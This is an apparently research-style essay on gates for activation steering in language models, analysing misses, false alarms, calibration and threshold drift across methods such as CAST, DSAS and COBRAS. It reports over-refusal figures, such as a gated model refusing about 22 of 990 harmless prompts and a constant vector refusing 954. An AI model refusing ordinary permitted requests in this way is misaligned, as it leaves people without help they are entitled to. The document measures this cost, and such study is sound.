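A continuous gate such as DSAS does both of these things and also skips neutral inputs, so its total gain combines three effects. Experimenters could separate them by using the known labels to add the full vector to every toxic prompt and nothing to neutral ones. Any further gain from DSAS would have to come from varying the steering strength within toxic prompts.

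The same switch would help in testing methods that also choose a direction for each input. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) divides steering into a stage that decides whether to intervene and a stage that constructs the vector. Experimenters could replace the first stage with the switch, then compare the constructed vectors with a single constant vector on the inputs that need steering. If the constructed vectors worked better, that would be evidence that those inputs need different changes, which a comparison between gated and ungated steering cannot provide.

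## What happens when the gate is wrong

An experimenter with labelled data can switch steering on for exactly the inputs that need it. A gate in use has no labels and makes two kinds of error: misses, where it stays closed on an input that needs steering, and false alarms, where it opens on an input that doesn't.

If a gate makes one all-or-nothing decision per prompt, a miss leaves the model responding as it would without steering, even to a harmful request. A false alarm makes it respond as it would with a constant vector, so it may refuse a question about the euro. On any single prompt, the result is no worse than the worse of these two responses.

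A wrong gate can do more harm when the method also infers what steering should achieve. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that predicts which answer steering should favour. It then tries steering at increasing numbers of layers, up to five, and keeps the setting that raises that answer's probability most. If the prediction is wrong, the method selects the setting that most favours the wrong answer. According to the paper, this is the method's only error that can make steering actively harmful.

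### When an imperfect gate is worth having

Let π be the prevalence, the share of inputs that need steering. Let B be the benefit of steering an input that needs it and C the cost of steering one that does not. The hit rate t is the share of inputs needing steering on which the gate opens, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of other inputs on which it opens. Compared with no steering, the average gain per input is

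constant vector: πB − (1 − π)C

gated vector: tπB − f(1 − π)C

Subtracting the first from the second gives

(1 − f)(1 − π)C − (1 − t)πB

so gating beats constant steering when

(1 − f)(1 − π)C > (1 − t)πB

The left side is the damage that the gate prevents, and the right side is the benefit that it loses through misses.

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the condition becomes B/C < 4(1 − π)/π. If half the inputs need steering, gating is better when B is less than 4C. If B and C are equal, gating is better when fewer than 80% of inputs need steering.

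The gate must also do better than no intervention, which requires tπB > f(1 − π)C. At the same rates, this means B/C > (1 − π)/(4π). The table combines the two conditions.

| Inputs that need steering | Steer nothing if B/C is | Use the gate if B/C is | Steer everything if B/C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 24.75 | 24.75 to 396 | above 396 |
| 10% | below 2.25 | 2.25 to 36 | above 36 |
| 50% | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 4 | above 4 |
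| 90% | below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.44 | above 0.44 |

In every row, the upper end of the gate's range is 16 times the lower end. This ratio equals t(1 − f)/(f(1 − t)), which depends only on the gate. If t equals f, the gate opens at random and never beats both alternatives, so the ratio is 1 and the range vanishes.

The formula counts all hits equally, so it overstates the loss when a gate mostly misses borderline inputs, where steering would have changed little, and understates it when the gate misses the most harmful ones. It also assumes the same steering strength with and without the gate, although a good gate often allows stronger steering.

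### When harmful prompts are rare

In Lee and colleagues' test of CAST, nearly half the prompts were harmful. The smallest Qwen model refused 90.7% of the harmful prompts and 2.2% of the harmless ones, so fewer than 3% of its refusals were mistakes. Most users of a chat model probably ask for harmful help much less often than that. The next table applies the same rates to 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful.

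| Steering | Harmful prompts refused, of 10 | Harmless prompts refused, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 0 |
| CAST | 9.1 | 21.8 |
| Constant vector | 10 | 954 |

With CAST, the model refuses about 9 harmful prompts and 22 harmless ones, so about seven in ten refusals are mistakes. Compared with no steering, CAST adds between four and five correct refusals and 22 incorrect ones. It is worth using only if one more correct refusal matters more than about five incorrect ones. With the constant vector, the model would refuse about one more harmful prompt than with CAST, but also more than 930 more harmless ones.

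These refusal rates are not the gate's own hit and false-alarm rates. A model may refuse a harmful prompt that the gate missed, and it may answer one that the gate caught if the vector fails. A rough calculation can separate these effects. Suppose the model refuses missed prompts at its unsteered rate and caught prompts at the rate for the ungated vector. For the Qwen model's harmful prompts, this gives

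90.7 = 100t + 45.8(1 − t)

and a hit rate of 83%. The same calculation gives 82% for OLMo and 81% for Hermes, with false-alarm rates between 1% and 2.3% across the three models. The Qwen gate may therefore miss about one harmful prompt in six, with the model's own refusals making up for nearly half of the misses. If the gate and the model tend to overlook the same prompts, the hit rate is higher, up to 91%.

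A model's own refusals can also make a gate look worse than it is. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a gate on RWKV-6, a non-transformer language model. The gate opened on all the jailbroken harmful prompts and on none of 100 harmless prompts with provocative wording. The model refused 32% of those harmless prompts with or without the gate. However, 100 prompts are too few to rule out a low false-alarm rate. A gate that wrongly opens on 3% of harmless prompts would pass the same test about one time in 20, and would open on about 30 of the 990 harmless prompts in the example.

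### Measured accuracy and calibration

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured gates separately from the vectors they control. When they fitted CAST to detect toxicity, its gates had F1 scores of 70% to 73% in three models. On a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, a gate that always opened would score 67%.

F1 also depends on the share of inputs that are toxic. A gate with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 has an F1 of 80% when half the inputs are toxic. When only 1% are, fewer than 4% of the inputs it flags are toxic, and its F1 falls to 7%.

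In Gemma 2 2B, the CAST trigger rarely opened. Toxicity fell only from 18.53% to 14.07%, compared with 4.51% for a constant vector. Perplexity and MMLU accuracy barely changed, so the limits on damage left room for stronger steering. More strength could not repair the result, because a closed gate multiplies any strength by zero. If the prompts that the gate misses are as toxic as the average, toxicity cannot fall below

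(1 − t) × 18.53%

Matching the constant vector would then take a hit rate of at least 76%, even if steering removed all toxicity wherever the gate opened.

The trigger had looked better when the experimenters selected it. Its F1 score was 72.8%, which requires a hit rate of at least 57% on the examples used to compute it. The test prompts came from a different collection, so the hit rate probably dropped when the inputs changed.

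The DSAS gates did better. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained them on 64 sentences and tested them on 600 other comments from the same dataset, half of them toxic. The gates reached 76% to 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A gate with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 would have 80% accuracy on balanced data.

They also checked calibration, or whether the gate's scores match the actual frequency of toxicity. Among comments that score about 0.7, roughly 70% should be toxic. The expected calibration error groups comments by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and the share that are toxic. It was low, between 0.025 and 0.049. Calibration matters for DSAS because the gate's output sets the amount of steering. But low calibration error doesn't imply accuracy. Half the comments in this set are toxic, so a gate that returned 0.5 for every comment would be perfectly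 calibrated but unable to distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

These figures are for whole comments, but DSAS steers individual tokens. In toxic posts where people had marked the toxic words, the gate ranked a toxic token above a non-toxic one 70% to 76% of the time. It therefore tends to steer toxic words more strongly than the others, but it makes many errors.

### The wrong prior

A gate calibrated on balanced data overestimates risk when toxic inputs are rare. If p₀ is its output and π is the actual prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected odds:

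p/(1 − p) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × [π/(1 − π)]

A gate output of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. For a logistic gate, subtracting 4.6 from the score before applying the S-shaped function makes this correction.

Fereidouni and colleagues assume for their neuron masks that source inputs are as likely as other inputs. They suggest a lower prior for source inputs where most traffic is benign and a higher one in adversarial settings, but leave the choice to future work.

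The right threshold depends on costs as well as on the prior. Steering an input with a probability p of needing it has a positive expected value when pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(B + C)

If a gate is trained on balanced data and opens when its output exceeds 0.5, then at a prevalence of 1% it opens whenever the actual probability exceeds 1%. That threshold is right if B is 99 times C, but if B and C are equal, the gate opens far too often.

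Lee and colleagues choose their threshold to maximise F1, which does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. They note that moving the threshold makes the gate stricter or more lenient, but do not explore this further. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried giving one class more weight when training their gates, which has a similar effect. This changed the amount of toxicity, but adjusting the steering strength gave better trade-offs overall.

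### How long an error lasts

CAST decides once per prompt whether to steer, so a false alarm steers the whole reply and a miss leaves the whole reply unsteered. A gate that checks every token can recover from an error, but it has more chances to make one. If each token has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-token reply has two on average and an 87% chance of at least one.

A few brief false triggers may do little harm. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) tested this in speech models that listen while they talk, using a method that adds a vector when the user interrupts. The experimenters also added the vector at random moments when nobody had interrupted, then had another model rate the answers. The ratings fell gradually as false triggers became more frequent.

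In some tasks, even a gate that finds the right moments may not improve the result. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model to reduce redundant doubt about its own work. A probe switched the steering off at about 28% of points, and a control switched it off at random at about the same rate.

| Rule for pausing the steering | Correct answers | Tokens saved | Productive episodes of doubt kept per response |
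|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 86.75% | 20.1% | 0.48 |
| Random | 87.75% | 29.5% | 0.24 |

The probe preserved twice as many productive episodes, but accuracy was no higher and the responses were longer. When the probe paused the steering, a whole run of mostly redundant doubt could continue. Without the random control, a reader might have credited the probe for accuracy that came from steering less often.

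### Hard gates, soft gates and noise

A soft gate can make partial errors. If it returns 0.4 on a toxic input that should get 0.9, the experimenter can compensate by raising α, although this also increases the steering on harmless inputs. If a hard gate wrongly returns 0, raising α has no effect on that input.

To test what happens when a soft gate learns nothing useful, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the activations used to train the gates for a Qwen model. As the noise grew, the trade-off between toxicity and damage approached that of the constant vector at about half strength. A classifier that finds no signal in balanced data predicts about 0.5 for every input, so the gate always applies the vector at about half strength.

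A gate that applies half the constant vector to every input also steers the inputs it is supposed to leave unchanged. The paper describes this as a safe fallback, because doubling α recovers the original vector. Its optional rule of scaling each gate by its accuracy avoids the unneeded steering.

A hard gate that opened on a random half of prompts would apply the same average amount of steering as the half-open gate, but the results would differ. If damage grows with the square of strength, steering every prompt at half strength does half as much total damage as steering half the prompts at full strength. If the wanted behaviour appears only above some strength, the half-open gate may have no useful effect, while the hard gate still works on half the prompts that need it.

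Random noise is also a mild failure, because it lowers the gate's confidence. Misleading training data can cause high-confidence errors, which the noise experiment does not test. For example, if all the toxic training examples are informal and all the others are formal, the gate may open almost fully on a friendly message full of slang.

### A fixed threshold on unfamiliar inputs

A gate can rank inputs just as well in a new setting and still have very different error rates. Suppose its scores average 0 on harmless prompts and 2 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the gate opens when a score is above 1.

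| Change in all scores | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Up by 1 | 98% | 50% | 0.92 |
| Down by 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.92 |

AUROC stays the same because it measures only the order of the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and warns that thresholds are not comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. A direction whose meaning shifts during a conversation can do more damage because it can also change the order of the scores.

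Developers commonly set the threshold on harmless examples, so that no more than a chosen share of them trigger the gate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that this share may not hold for real conversations, which can differ substantially from curated instructions. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) measured such a change for a gate meant to reduce the recitation of training text. The gate was set to open on 10% of positions in a large text collection, and it did so on new text from the same collection, but it opened on 3.8% of positions in answers with many numbers and on 12.7% in chat instructions. Nobody had labelled the positions, so these rates don't show how often the gate was wrong.

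*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that activation probes also have trouble with long and multi-turn conversations.

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a stricter test for false alarms. For *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 900 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful and a safe prompt that share a setting. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks how to pass illicit money through a film's crowdfunding campaign, and the safe one asks how to market such a campaign legitimately. Running a gate on both prompts would show whether it detects the harmful purpose or only the setting. People can also construct inputs to mislead a gate, so its error rates on ordinary inputs may not hold for those inputs.

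Some calibration methods do not always return a threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used probes to predict when robot-control models would fail. One standard method always returned a threshold, but it met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones. Learn-then-Test returns a threshold only when the calibration data support the target. It met its targets in far more runs on new tasks, though it could still miss them.

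Some gates still work on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied the errors models make when matching entities in a text to their obligations. In all six models tested, a probe fitted only once detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, even when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. With two changes at once, the probe still did better in five of the six. The paper's intervention steers only when the answer decoded by the probe differs from the model's answer, and it raised accuracy in all eight models tested. This gate compares two answers, so it does not depend on a numerical threshold that could drift.

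### Weakening steering far from the calibration data

Another approach is to steer less when an input is unlike the examples behind the vector. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, propose a support gate that does this. Their steering method, COBRAS, computes a direction from nearby examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The gate scores how well those examples support steering a new prompt, then finds the share r of reference prompts with better support. It multiplies the strength by

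g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

where p is a chosen coverage level. With p = 0.7, a prompt with better support than at least 30% of the reference prompts gets full steering. If 85% of the reference prompts have better support, it gets half, and if all of them do, it gets none.

Dalili and colleagues fitted several methods on TruthfulQA, then tested whether steering damaged other abilities. They also built a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It measures the distance from the prompt's activation to examples of the unwanted behaviour. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, with TruthfulQA again scored for both truth and informativeness.

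| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Constant vector | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| Constant vector with distance gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS without a gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with distance gate | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS with support gate | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

The constant vector reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by two-thirds. The distance gate restored that accuracy but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.4 points. COBRAS without a gate did even more damage than the constant vector, although it adapts its direction to each input.

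The support gate weakens steering on some familiar prompts by design. If r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gate value is (1 + p)/2, or 85% for p = 0.7. The measured average on TruthfulQA was 85.1%. In Llama, the average was 50% and 31% on two other sets of factual questions, 7% on mathematics and 0% on MMLU. Both factual sets used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, while the mathematics and MMLU prompts had different formats. The gate may therefore respond partly to format, and a question that needs steering might not get it because of its format.

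Both of these gates measure how familiar an input is rather than whether it needs steering. Closing on unfamiliar inputs makes sense when steering them is likely to do harm. But if the vector makes a model refuse dangerous requests, closing on unfamiliar inputs would leave a new kind of dangerous request unsteered. Both gates are also set at the last token of the prompt and stay fixed for the whole reply.

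The distance gate is very sensitive to its threshold. An input 1% closer than the reference distance gets 88% of the steering, and one 1% farther away gets 12%. Dalili and colleagues set this distance at a percentile of the distances between examples. In Llama, raising it from the 98th percentile to the 99.5th increased the TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but caused many false alarms, which cut mathematics accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. In Mistral 7B, the 98th percentile caused many misses, and the TruthfulQA score was only 42.7%, compared with 36.9% without steering and 59.5% at the 99.5th percentile. Mistral's mathematics accuracy stayed near 36% at both settings.

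A mismatch in the calibration data helps explain this sensitivity. The experimenters set the reference distance using questions with answers attached, but the gate runs on the prompt before any answer exists. In Llama, the typical TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile of the reference distances and the typical mathematics prompt at the 99.2nd. The support gate uses prompts without answers for both calibration and testing. Raising its coverage from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced mathematics accuracy more gradually, from 49.7% to 43.6%.

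### Gates that read steered activations

Later DSAS gates read activations that earlier steering has changed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured toxicity with all the gates running, so their results include any harm this causes.

If the vector raises the gate's score, a small false alarm can grow. Suppose three layers each have the gate S(2x − 2), where x is the activation's component along the gate's direction, and steering increases x by at most 1. A harmless input starts at x = 0.5.

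| Layer | x before steering | Gate | x after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Third | 1.16 | 0.58 | 1.73 |

The gate opens wider at each layer, although the input itself never became more toxic.

A false alarm early in a reply can also feed back through the generated text, because it changes the next words and the gate then reads them. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* measured how often its gate opened on fixed text and cautions that the gate's readings may change during generation.

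To check for feedback between layers, experimenters can run the same fixed text with and without steering and compare the gate's readings at each layer. To check for feedback through the text, they can have the steered and unsteered models each write replies, run the unsteered model over both sets, and compare the gate's readings. If steering raises the readings on harmless prompts in either test, it is causing some of the gate's false alarms.
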